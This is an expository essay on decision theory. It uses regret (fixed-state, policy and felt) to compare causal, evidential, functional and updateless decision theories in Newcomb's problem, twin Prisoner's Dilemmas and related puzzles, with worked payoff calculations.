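# Judging Decision Policies by Regret When an Agent Faces Predictors or Copies of Itself

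## Predictors, copies and the main decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) ought to choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. Most of the subject concerns choices that nobody has predicted. For example, a farmer decides whether to plant early, and the weather is the same whatever she decides. A smaller branch studies cases where somebody has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction, or where an exact copy of the agent faces the same choice. The agent's choice is then correlated with what others do but does not cause it, and philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about how the agent should choose.

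One way to approach the disagreement is through regret. Regret here is how much better the agent's payoff would have been under some alternative, judged in hindsight, whether or not the agent feels bad about it. The comparison is easy for the farmer because the same rain would have fallen either way. It is ambiguous with a predictor because one can hold the forecast fixed and change only the choice, or let the forecast change with the choice, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. The question is whether to judge a decision policy (a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe) by whether the agent would regret it in hindsight, and if so, by which comparison.

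### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor (a party that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice) put the million in box B if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing can now change what is in the box, and the agent knows all this.

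| | Predictor expected one-boxing (B full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (B empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Write q for the predictor's accuracy: the probability that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice the agent makes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set it at 99%. In the version that Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, tells, the agent has watched the predictor play a thousand games without a miss. The sums below use q = 0.9, since nothing in the problem needs a near-infallible predictor. (Nozick added that the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to toss a coin. Yudkowsky drops that rule and assumes that the predictor can foresee the toss as well.)

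In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better whatever is already in the boxes. But in the two cells where the forecast was right, the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,000. Both comparisons are correct, and people disagree about which should guide the choice. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

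### Two formulas and two verdicts

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. To value an act *a*, the agent supposes that it does *a*, revises its beliefs accordingly, and works out what payoff to expect:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s), summed over the states s

Here s is a state the world might be in (box B full, or box B empty), u(a, s) is the payoff of the act in that state, and P(s | a) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in the state conditional on the act. With q = 0.9:

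- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So the evidential agent one-boxes, and it isn't close. For general q the comparison is between $1,000,000 × q and $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − q), and the two are equal at q = 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. At 99% the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the evidential agent's first figure, which looks like a slip: the same probabilities give $990,000 when they repeat the sum for another agent.)

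The formula is undefined for any act to which the agent assigns zero probability, because it uses credences conditional on that act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent already certain of two-boxing therefore cannot assign a value to one-boxing, and so two-boxes. The calculation above assumes that the agent is at least slightly uncertain about what it will do.

On causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The formula looks almost the same:

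U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(a, K), summed over the causal situations K

A causal situation K is a full account of what each available act would bring about. Newcomb's problem has two causal situations. If box B is full, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it is empty, they would yield $0 and $1,000. Unlike EDT, CDT uses the unconditional probability P(K), so the agent applies the same credences to every act it considers. Let p be the agent's credence that box B is full.

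- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of p. The agent may well have used the accuracy q to arrive at p, but p cancels because it is the same in both lines.

Many authors write CDT using the operator do(a), introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, instead of the sum over causal situations. To evaluate do(one-box), the agent sets the act to one-boxing in its model of the world, removes the influence of the act's usual causes, and recalculates only what is causally downstream of the act. The contents of box B are not downstream, so their probability does not change. Both ways of writing CDT give the same expected utilities in Newcomb's problem.

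Consider an agent that is nearly sure it will two-box and therefore thinks the box is full with probability of about 0.1. Two-boxing is worth about $101,000 to it by both the causal and the evidential formula. The formulas disagree only about one-boxing, the act it is not going to perform, which is worth $100,000 by the causal formula and $900,000 by the evidential one. More generally, Yudkowsky observes that both theories multiply the same payoffs by probabilities and agree about the act the agent performs (provided the causal agent knows in advance what it will do), and that "the dispute is over the consequences of decisions not made." No experiment settles that dispute directly. It also makes regret an awkward standard here, because regret is itself a claim about what an act not performed would have paid.

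### Copies, and what "acausal" means

The second standard case is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this case, the other player is a copy that reasons in the same way from the same information in a separate room. The causal agent defects because its choice has no effect on the copy's. The evidential agent cooperates because its cooperation is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same problem as Newcomb's, with the copy in the predictor's place.

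Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, stress that each player in their Prisoner's Dilemma between copies wants only its own payoff, and that the case for cooperating is that the two players cannot choose differently. A Newcomb-like problem can also arise without an exact copy. They describe an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy.

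Writers call such situations acausal because another party's behaviour depends on what the agent decides, though the decision does not cause it. No signal passes, and nothing travels backwards in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both display 7336. Anyone who reads one display knows what is on the other, although neither calculator affects the other. Ordinary causation usually occurs earlier, when the predictor studies the agent or somebody makes the copy. What the agent was like then influences both the forecast and the choice, but the choice does not influence the forecast.

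"Depends" is the contested word in that definition. A causal decision theorist can grant every correlation in the story and still deny that a correlation of this kind is a reason to act. And there are cases where nearly everyone agrees with the causal theorist. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who enjoys smoking wonders whether to smoke. Doing so would be bad news, since it suggests that she has the lesion, and the plain evidential formula tells against it. Yet abstaining would not remove the lesion, so she would give up the pleasure for nothing. (Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who knows her own desires already has the bad news before she chooses, so that the act adds no further evidence.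 Yudkowsky and Soares note that this defence leads to smoking here and to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.)

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the lesion from the predictor by how the correlation with the agent's choice arises. The predictor works out what the agent will decide, and so in some sense runs through the agent's reasoning. The lesion involves no such modelling and is merely more common in people who smoke. Their test is whether a causal agent would bind herself in advance if given the chance. She would gladly bind herself to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

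### Choosing a computation, or a whole policy

Three newer theories start from that difference. The agent one-boxes under all three, and they differ from CDT and EDT in what they take the agent to be choosing.

In timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, the agent chooses the output of the abstract computation it is running. If the predictor ran the same computation yesterday, or a copy is running it next door, the output is the same there too, so the agent picks the output that is best once all those places are counted. The theory is called "timeless" because the computation has no date, though the agent still exists in time and its choice does not change the past. When the agent imagines two-boxing, it imagines a world in which the computation outputs two-boxing wherever it runs, including inside the predictor.

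Functional decision theory keeps the central idea and states it with Pearl's do operator. A causal agent intervenes on its physical act, do(act = a), while a functional agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, and everything that depends on that output, including forecasts and copies, varies with it. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a functional agent takes one box because it calculates the same expected payoffs as an evidential agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. They also show that it smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion does not depend on the function's output.

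Updateless decision theory instead changes the standpoint from which the agent judges its options. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, the best agent is the one with the best policy as estimated by its prior beliefs, those it held before observing anything. The agent chooses that policy and keeps to it whatever it then observes, even when another act now looks better.

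In the ordinary Newcomb problem, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, because the agent observes nothing relevant beforehand. If box B is transparent, the agent may see that it is full or empty, and in each case can take one box or both, so there are four policies. One of them is "take one box if B is full, both if it is empty". An agent that updates looks at the box and then works out which act is best, while an updateless agent compares the four policies.

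The theory reached that form in two steps. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) described an agent, later called "updateless", that chooses its program's output for the particular input it has received. It does this by working out the logical consequences of that output, without explicitly revising its beliefs. Dai then found that an agent choosing one output at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong, somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers each case separately may choose $10 in both, if it expects to choose $10 in the other case, whereas an agent that chooses a whole policy takes $20. In the repaired version, as formulated in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the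 agent first calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, chooses the best, and only then consults the input.

An agent can adopt either of these changes without the other. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless variant of CDT, which picks the best whole policy but counts only causal effects. It does better than ordinary CDT in some problems with predictors but fails in others, where the predictor modeled the agent too early for the agent's choice of policy to affect that model. Whether an agent would regret a policy therefore depends on both which beliefs it judges from and what it lets vary along with the policy.

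None of the three has displaced the older theories. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, traces the dispute to Yudkowsky and Soares's measure of rationality, which is how good a pattern of behaviour is for the agent who has it. A two-boxer can reject that measure and still agree that one-boxers end up with more money. Functional decision theory also has a technical difficulty. To apply its formula, an agent needs to know what else would be different if its decision function had a different output. The function could not in fact have had a different output, so the agent has to reason about a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has a correct map of these dependencies, and they call the problem of how to draw one perhaps the largest open question about their theory.

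## What an agent compares when it asks whether it regrets a policy

Regret is the result of a subtraction:

regret = value of the best alternative − value of what the agent got

If the agent's own option counts among the alternatives, regret is never negative, and it is zero when nothing else would have done better. The agent's actual payoff is usually clear, but the payoff from the best alternative isn't, because the agent didn't take it. That payoff is undefined until someone specifies what stays fixed when the agent imagines the alternative, what the agent may change, and whose beliefs are used to evaluate the result.

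Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes a game-show version of Newcomb's problem by Viger, Hefer and Viger. A contestant takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000, mumbling, "Good thing I took both boxes or I'd have gotten nothing." She holds the empty box constant, and on that comparison she is right. The three favour one-boxing and seem to have meant the line as a joke at her expense. They hold constant how the predictor works and let the forecast change. On their comparison, if she had been the sort of person who takes one box, the predictor would probably have filled it.

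An agent's regret also depends on what it may change. In the coin example from LessWrong, mismatched choices earn nothing. Suppose the agent takes $10 after either result. If it may change only what it does after heads, the change would cost it the $10, so it has no regret. If it may change its whole policy, it could have earned $20, so its regret is $10. The payer follows the same rule in both comparisons.

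Whether an agent regrets a policy depends on the beliefs it uses to judge that policy. Suppose a bet pays $30 if a fair coin lands heads and costs $10 if it lands tails. Before the toss, accepting is worth $10 on average and declining is worth nothing, so an agent that accepts has no regret. After tails, it has a regret of $10, even though the policy was not at fault. Someone who knew each result in advance would average $15, so even the best policy for an agent that cannot see the coin falls short of hindsight by $5 on average. *Where Should Learning Live* (2026), a paper on machine learning, states the general point that the best expected result of any one option differs from the expected result of picking the best option each time in hindsight.

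The agent's own choice can also be evidence. Someone who has just taken both boxes has reason to think that box B is empty. So the agent might judge a policy before it observes anything (the ex ante standpoint), after it has observed something, or once it knows what it chose. Much of the literature focuses on the later standpoints. Desire Reflection concerns the preferences an agent expects to have once it knows more, and a choice is ratifiable if it still looks best, judged by its causal effects, once the agent is sure of making it.

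### Newcomb's problem as a regret table

Fixed-state regret is how much better another choice would have done with the predictions and the copies' choices left as they were. If s is the actual state and u(a, s) the payoff of act *a* in it, the fixed-state regret of *a* is

max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

Since two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either state, the one-boxer's fixed-state regret is always $1,000 and the two-boxer's is always zero. The last column of the table gives the policy regret, which allows the forecast to change with the agent's policy.

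| | Fixed-state regret, box B full | Fixed-state regret, box B empty | Policy regret at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $0 | $0 | $799,000 |

The fixed-state columns require no probabilities, so it doesn't matter here whose beliefs are used to judge. An agent can also apply minimax regret using only these columns. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 for people who cannot put probabilities on the states. The agent finds the largest possible regret for each option and chooses the option with the smallest one. For example, an investor who doesn't know which way interest rates will go might face a worst regret of 7 points of return with stocks, 5 with bonds and 11 in the money market. By Savage's rule she buys bonds, even if they would never be the best of the three.

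In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a worst-case regret of $1,000 and two-boxing has a worst-case regret of zero, so an agent that follows Savage's rule takes both boxes. An option that dominates all the others has zero regret in every column of the payoff table, so no rule for comparing those regrets will rank another option above it.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the usual requirement that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts. The contents of box B are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent, since one-boxers mostly find the box full. An evidential theorist can therefore object to using the box's contents as the columns and instead use "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the agent does.

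The agent can keep the same payoffs and subtraction as before but hold constant whether the forecast was right. A two-boxer whom the predictor got right then has a regret of $999,000, because a one-boxer whom the predictor got right would have received $1,000,000. A one-boxer whom the predictor got wrong has a regret of $1,001,000. The average regret is $899,100 for two-boxing and $100,100 for one-boxing, a gap of $799,000 in favour of one-boxing.

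### When the forecast follows the policy

Policy regret is how much better the agent would have done under another policy, with predictors and copies responding to that policy. Write F(π) for the forecast that policy π would bring about, and V for the expected payoff. The policy regret of π is

max over π′ of V(π′, F(π′)) − V(π, F(π))

The term "policy regret" comes from learning theory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) contrasts it with external regret, the form of fixed-state regret summed over many rounds. External regret assumes that an opponent would have behaved the same whatever the learner did. Policy regret instead compares the learner's results with what the best fixed policy would have achieved, given the responses it would have induced. Newcomb's problem is a case with one round and one response.

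If the predictor is right 90% of the time under either policy, the $799,000 in the table is the gap between the $900,000 and $101,000 that the evidential agent calculated. If the predictor's accuracy is q under either policy, one-boxing earns $2,000,000 × q − $1,001,000 more than two-boxing on average. This difference is zero at q = 0.5005. The one-boxer has the policy regret below that accuracy, and the two-boxer has it above. At 0.6, two-boxing has a policy regret of $199,000. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 0.6, but Neal, himself a two-boxer in such cases, thinks many people would take one. With a small prize x and a large prize z, the threshold is ½ × (1 + x/z), so it is only 0.55 when the large prize is ten times the small one.

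The threshold is the same as the one for EDT, but policy regret is not the same thing as EDT's expected payoffs. The calculation assumes that the predictor would still be right 90% of the time if the agent had a different policy, and even an accurate predictor might not be. Neal describes predictors that sort people into categories. Such a predictor might forecast that a philosophy graduate student will take both boxes because nearly all philosophy graduate students do. A student who came to favour one-boxing would still be a philosophy graduate student, so the predictor would still leave her box empty. In her case one-boxing has a policy regret of $1,000 and two-boxing has none, however accurate the predictor's record.

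The comparison depends on how much the predictor's forecast would change if the agent's policy changed. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, calls this quantity Δ. It is the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if an outside intervention made the agent follow CDT, minus the same probability if the intervention made the agent follow EDT. Two-boxing is the better policy if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. If the predictor remains 90% accurate under the intervention, then Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the policy regret of two-boxing is 0.8 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, the familiar $799,000. If the forecast depends only on age and education, Δ is zero.

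The same reasoning applies when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. No policy about smoking would remove the lesion, so the smoker has no policy regret, even though her smoking was evidence that she had the lesion.

Policy regret also changes the result of Savage's minimax rule. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of machine learning from rewards, defines a policy's maximum regret over a class of possible environments. Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 1 and that the forecast follows its policy. The maximum policy regret is $1,000 for one-boxing, at an accuracy of 0.5, and $999,000 for two-boxing, at an accuracy of 1. An agent minimizing its maximum regret therefore takes one box. Savage's rule leads to two-boxing only when the agent's uncertainty is about what the box contains.

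### Regret as a feeling

Psychologists and economists often use the word for something else. In regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, people dislike finding out that they chose worse than they might have, and they take that into account when they choose. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, write the regret after a chosen lottery has produced outcome y as

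Σ pᵢ × f(u(xᵢ) − u(y)), summed over the outcomes xᵢ of the lottery not chosen

Here pᵢ is the probability of xᵢ, and f turns a shortfall in utility into an amount of regret. The person prefers the lottery with the smaller average regret. If f is a straight line through zero, this rule is ordinary expected utility. Other shapes of f can account for choices that expected utility cannot. For example, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that regret theory yields this pattern only if one large shortfall causes more regret than the same shortfall split in two.

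The feeling of regret is part of the payoff, and it depends on what the person finds out. Somebody who takes $40 for certain over a coin toss worth $100 or nothing has little to feel bad about if nobody ever tosses the coin. Fixed-state and policy regret don't depend on whether anyone learns the outcome. An agent can also care about the feeling. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that an agent's utilities can depend on what its other options would have produced, as in regret theory, and still satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so long as its preferences range over all those potential outcomes. But an agent that adds the feeling to its payoffs has changed the decision problem and must still choose a policy for the new one.

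Regret theory shares a difficulty with the other two notions. Suppose someone picks one of two lotteries, each of which pays $100 on the toss of a fair coin. If both pay on heads of the same coin, she never regrets her pick. If they use separate coins, she regrets it a quarter of the time, and if one pays on heads and the other on tails of the same coin, half the time. Each lottery taken alone has the same odds in all three cases. As Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan point out, the joint probability of the two outcomes is extra information that somebody has to supply. In Newcomb's problem, the missing information is whether a two-boxer who gets $1,000 would have got nothing or $1,000,000 by one-boxing.

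### Does the test assume its own answer?

That gap leads to a worry about circularity. Let V(a) be what act *a* would yield according to some theory of counterfactuals, that is, of what would have happened if things had gone differently. An agent that always picks the act with the highest V has a regret, measured by V, of

max over b of V(b) − V(a) = 0

This is true of any V. CDT passes a regret test built on causal counterfactuals but fails one built on policies by $799,000. An agent that chooses whole policies passes the policy test but fails the causal one by $1,000. Neither figure should persuade anyone who rejects the counterfactual behind it. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, finds the same standoff in the usual arguments, which rest on incompatible estimates of what two-boxing would yield. The one-boxer estimates that it would yield only the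 small prize, while the two-boxer estimates that it would yield the small prize plus whatever one-boxing would.

The result is guaranteed only if the agent judges the act with the same beliefs it used to choose it. Hoang also gives a case where the agent expects to make what it considers a mistake. A predictor knows the probability the agent gives to taking each of n boxes, and puts the prize in the first box with a probability of 1/n or less. There is always such a box, since the probabilities add up to one. The agent can work out which box it is, yet must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to taking a different one, which is at least 90% with ten boxes. If it became confident of taking the right box, the prize would be elsewhere. So even if everybody agrees on the counterfactual, a regret test can show that a theory's choices look bad to the same agent at another time, or once the agent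 takes its own choice into account.

Regret cannot determine which counterfactual to use, so that choice needs a separate argument. Ordinary speech does not help much. Gallow notes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions of CDT used "if I were to" sentences with hardly a mention of causation. But Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that on one plausible reading of such sentences, the early theory of Gibbard and Harper agrees with EDT.

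Determinism makes the problem harder, because if the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe fix everything, a different choice seems to require either a broken law or a different past. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that standard theories of counterfactuals have to accept one of these, although both seem false when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. He proposes an account on which both are false. A two-boxer needs an account like this, because if the past could have been different, perhaps the forecast could have been too.

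Pearl's causal networks don't settle the matter either. *Decision theory*, a post on how agents compute what "would" happen, names at least three plausible ways to use them. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares call it natural to let a twin's action vary with one's own, but they defend functional decision theory, in which the problem of logically impossible suppositions remains unsolved.

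Another argument depends on how the predictor works. Neal argues that people who picture a predictor that works from categories will see that the forecast is fixed and that taking both boxes is right. But he thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the participant then cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice might therefore cause the forecast, so CDT itself recommends taking one box. This narrows the disagreement, because in the simulation case, holding fixed only what the act does not cause no longer means holding the forecast fixed. But the argument doesn't show which counterfactual is correct in general.

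Sjölander looks for a common standard for comparing decision theories, and objects that a theory's own expected value cannot serve as one. The proposal is to imagine a policymaker who can decide, say through education, which decision theory a whole population follows, and to compare the average payoffs. If people's beliefs are accurate and a theory affects their payoffs only through their acts, as in the smoking case, CDT does at least as well as EDT. In Newcomb's problem, EDT does better if Δ is above x/z. The comparison is causal throughout, so a causal theorist cannot object that it relies on mysterious dependence. She can reply that it evaluates a programme of education, while the person facing the two boxes has a different question to answer. That reply seems fair. The standard is a form of policy regret, and it leaves open why anyone should consult it after the predictor has filled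 the boxes.

One could also ignore the untaken options and compare only what agents receive. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does this, and uses a version of Newcomb's problem to show how minimizing regret can go wrong. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + 0.5p, and option 2 pays 0.25p more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 and has a fixed-state regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 gets 0.25 and has no regret, because both options pay the same when p is zero. In between, the regret is p²/4, so regret and reward both rise with p. An agent that minimizes its regret here therefore gets the smallest reward available, and it lowers its regret only by making the option it doesn't take worth less.

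A two-boxer can accept all these sums. The agent that earned 0.75 could have earned 1, while the agent that earned 0.25 got the most its options allowed. The higher earnings count in favour of option 1 only if an agent is responsible for the options it faces as well as for its choice among them.

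## Whether foreseeably ending up poorer counts against a decision

One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers, and anyone who knows the predictor's record can foresee this. So before the game starts, a two-boxer can expect to end up wishing she reasoned the way one-boxers do. The main argument for judging policies by policy regret starts from that wish. If a theory predictably leaves its followers poorer and wishing they had followed another one, perhaps the theory is wrong about what they should have done.

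### Regretting one's own rationality

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues bluntly that rational agents should win. He objects to philosophers' usual practice of first defining a reasonable decision and then asking whether reasonable agents end up with a lot of money. He would instead start with the agents who end up with the most money, work out why they do, and use the answer to define "reasonable".

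His main target is an exchange from James Joyce's book on the foundations of CDT. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse a further $1,000. Rachel takes the $1,000 and has no million, while Irene refuses it and has the million. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse, and Rachel readily admits that she does. But she explains that she is wishing for Irene's options, and she still thinks that both types should take the $1,000.

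Yudkowsky doesn't accept this. The psychologist pays whoever he expects to refuse, whatever their reasons. If he were paying for genes, Rachel could sensibly envy Irene's, but as it is she envies only a choice that she could have made herself. Yudkowsky partly defines rationality as never ending up envying someone else's "mere choices", and he holds that an agent that does should perform the act it envies.

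Rachel's policy regret is $999,000 if the psychologist is never wrong. She and Yudkowsky can agree on that figure, and that she should have made herself a refuser beforehand if she had the chance. Yudkowsky expects a program that can rewrite itself to do that. Rachel and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the regret shows that she made a mistake when she made her choice.

Yudkowsky also considers a version with higher stakes, in which box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing the agent's dying daughter and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. Few parents would want to explain that they came home with only the weaker serum because taking both boxes was reasonable. The example makes the loss harder to dismiss, but it doesn't answer the causal argument that leaving box A behind cannot help the daughter, whatever is in box B. Yudkowsky says his post is not a knockdown criticism of CDT.

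### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In 1981 Lewis reported that one-boxers had taken to taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned the taunt into a numbered argument in 2012, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces. In substance it runs:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
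2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone facing Newcomb's problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. A two-boxer can accept the first two steps of their argument, because nobody disputes the averages. She will question whether those averages are drawn from comparable cases, and whether anything follows from them about how to choose.

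In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells warns against completing the argument with the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it maximizes expected return. Expected return here is defined by the evidential formula, so anyone who adds this premise has assumed EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the best explanation would be that EDT gives good advice and CDT gives bad advice. This version doesn't require assuming EDT, but it fails if something else better explains the difference in wealth.

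### Poorer choices or poorer opportunities

Causal theorists instead argue that one-boxers end up richer because they had a better opportunity before they chose anything. Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed this explanation in 1978, and Lewis endorsed it in 1981. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, whereas a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have got nothing by taking one box. The two-boxer therefore took the larger amount available to her, and the one-boxer took the smaller amount available to him. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* compares the wealth argument to urging people to fly first class because everyone in first class is rich.

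Wells illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an observer looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if he judged that the agent had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only that box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes every month and usually makes $1,000. Nobody would conclude that Green is choosing badly, because Green takes all the money available, while Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time.

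EDT also recommends taking both boxes here, because Green knows the colour of her own eyes and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Policy regret gives the same answer, as it did for the smoker with the lesion, because Green has no policy regret and Blue has a policy regret of $1,000. The case therefore refutes any argument that infers an agent's rationality from its wealth alone, but defenders of policy regret don't need such an argument.

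Wells applies the point to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the predictor uses a brain scan. The predictor fills the box if the scan finds a certain neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with E then get golden opportunities, just as blue-eyed people did. For a causal theorist, this is enough to show that ending up poorer doesn't count against two-boxing, because the agent has E or lacks it before she chooses. Someone who judges by policy regret will first ask whether coming to favour one-boxing would have given her E, as they would with Neal's predictors that sort people into categories. If it would not, they can treat E the same way as eye colour.

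### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Lewis looked for a case in which causal agents could put the same taunt to evidential ones and concluded that there was none. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007), which proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, dismisses the taunt as an objection to CDT. The version published in 2008 also offers a case that seems to let causal agents put the taunt to evidential ones.

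The Yankees win 90% of a long series of baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary must make one of two bets.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary bets on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Mary bets on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win her bet, but not which team will win.

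Suppose Mary follows EDT and hears that she will win her bet. A bet on the Red Sox is then sure to bring $2 and a bet on the Yankees $1, so she backs the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose it, a bet on the Red Sox costs her $1 and a bet on the Yankees $2, so she backs the Red Sox again. She therefore backs them in every game, and they lose nine games in ten. Her average result is 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70.

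If Mary follows CDT, she holds the probability that the Yankees will win fixed while she compares the bets. As long as she has no opinion about which bet she will make, the predictor's news leaves that probability at 90%. The Yankees bet is then worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and the Red Sox bet is worth −$0.70. She backs the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, offers a causal account of why news like this misleads people. In his example, Santa has left one gift for the agent and one for her sister, and one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle who can see the future tells her that the gift with the sticker will turn out to hold the toy. Where she puts the sticker affects what she should believe about the gifts but not what Santa put in them,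 though the news tempts her to put it on her own. Gallow advises looking at the choice as a better-informed friend would. If the sister values the toy at $100 and would pay $90 to have the sticker on her own gift, a friend who can see inside both gifts will think she is wasting $90, wherever the toy is. Likewise, a friend of Mary's who already knew that the Yankees were going to win would want her to back the Yankees, whatever the predictor had told her about her bet.

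*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) briefly reports two objections that Ahmed and Price made to the baseball case. The first is that it is odd to have predictions about whether bets will win. This objection is weak by itself, since Newcomb's predictor is odd too. The second, which matters more, is that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies. As Wells explains it, the evidential agent never makes a bet that she expects to do worse. Before she hears whether she will win her bet, she expects the Yankees bet to do better, and EDT recommends it. After she hears, she expects the Red Sox bet to do better, and EDT recommends that one. Among people who hear that they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among people who hear that they will lose, Red Sox backers also do $1 better than Yankees backers. The loss of 70 cents appears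 only if one evaluates the advice EDT gives after the news by the odds from before the news.

Both sides have the arithmetic right. Red Sox backers do better than Yankees backers within each group, but worse overall because they are mostly in the losing group. They are told they will win their bet before 10% of games, while Yankees backers are told this before 90%.

Schwarz answers the second objection as Ahmed restates it in a later book. Ahmed holds that an outcome is foreseeable, in the sense that matters, only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. Schwarz grants that followers of EDT don't foreseeably do worse in the baseball case in this sense, but he questions why anyone should judge a decision rule that way. The option that foreseeably does better in Ahmed's sense is the one EDT recommends, so the argument for EDT assumes EDT. Suppose instead that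 "foreseeably" has its ordinary meaning and covers whatever an onlooker can see from the running totals. Then one-boxers foreseeably do better than two-boxers, but followers of CDT also foreseeably do better than followers of EDT in the baseball case.

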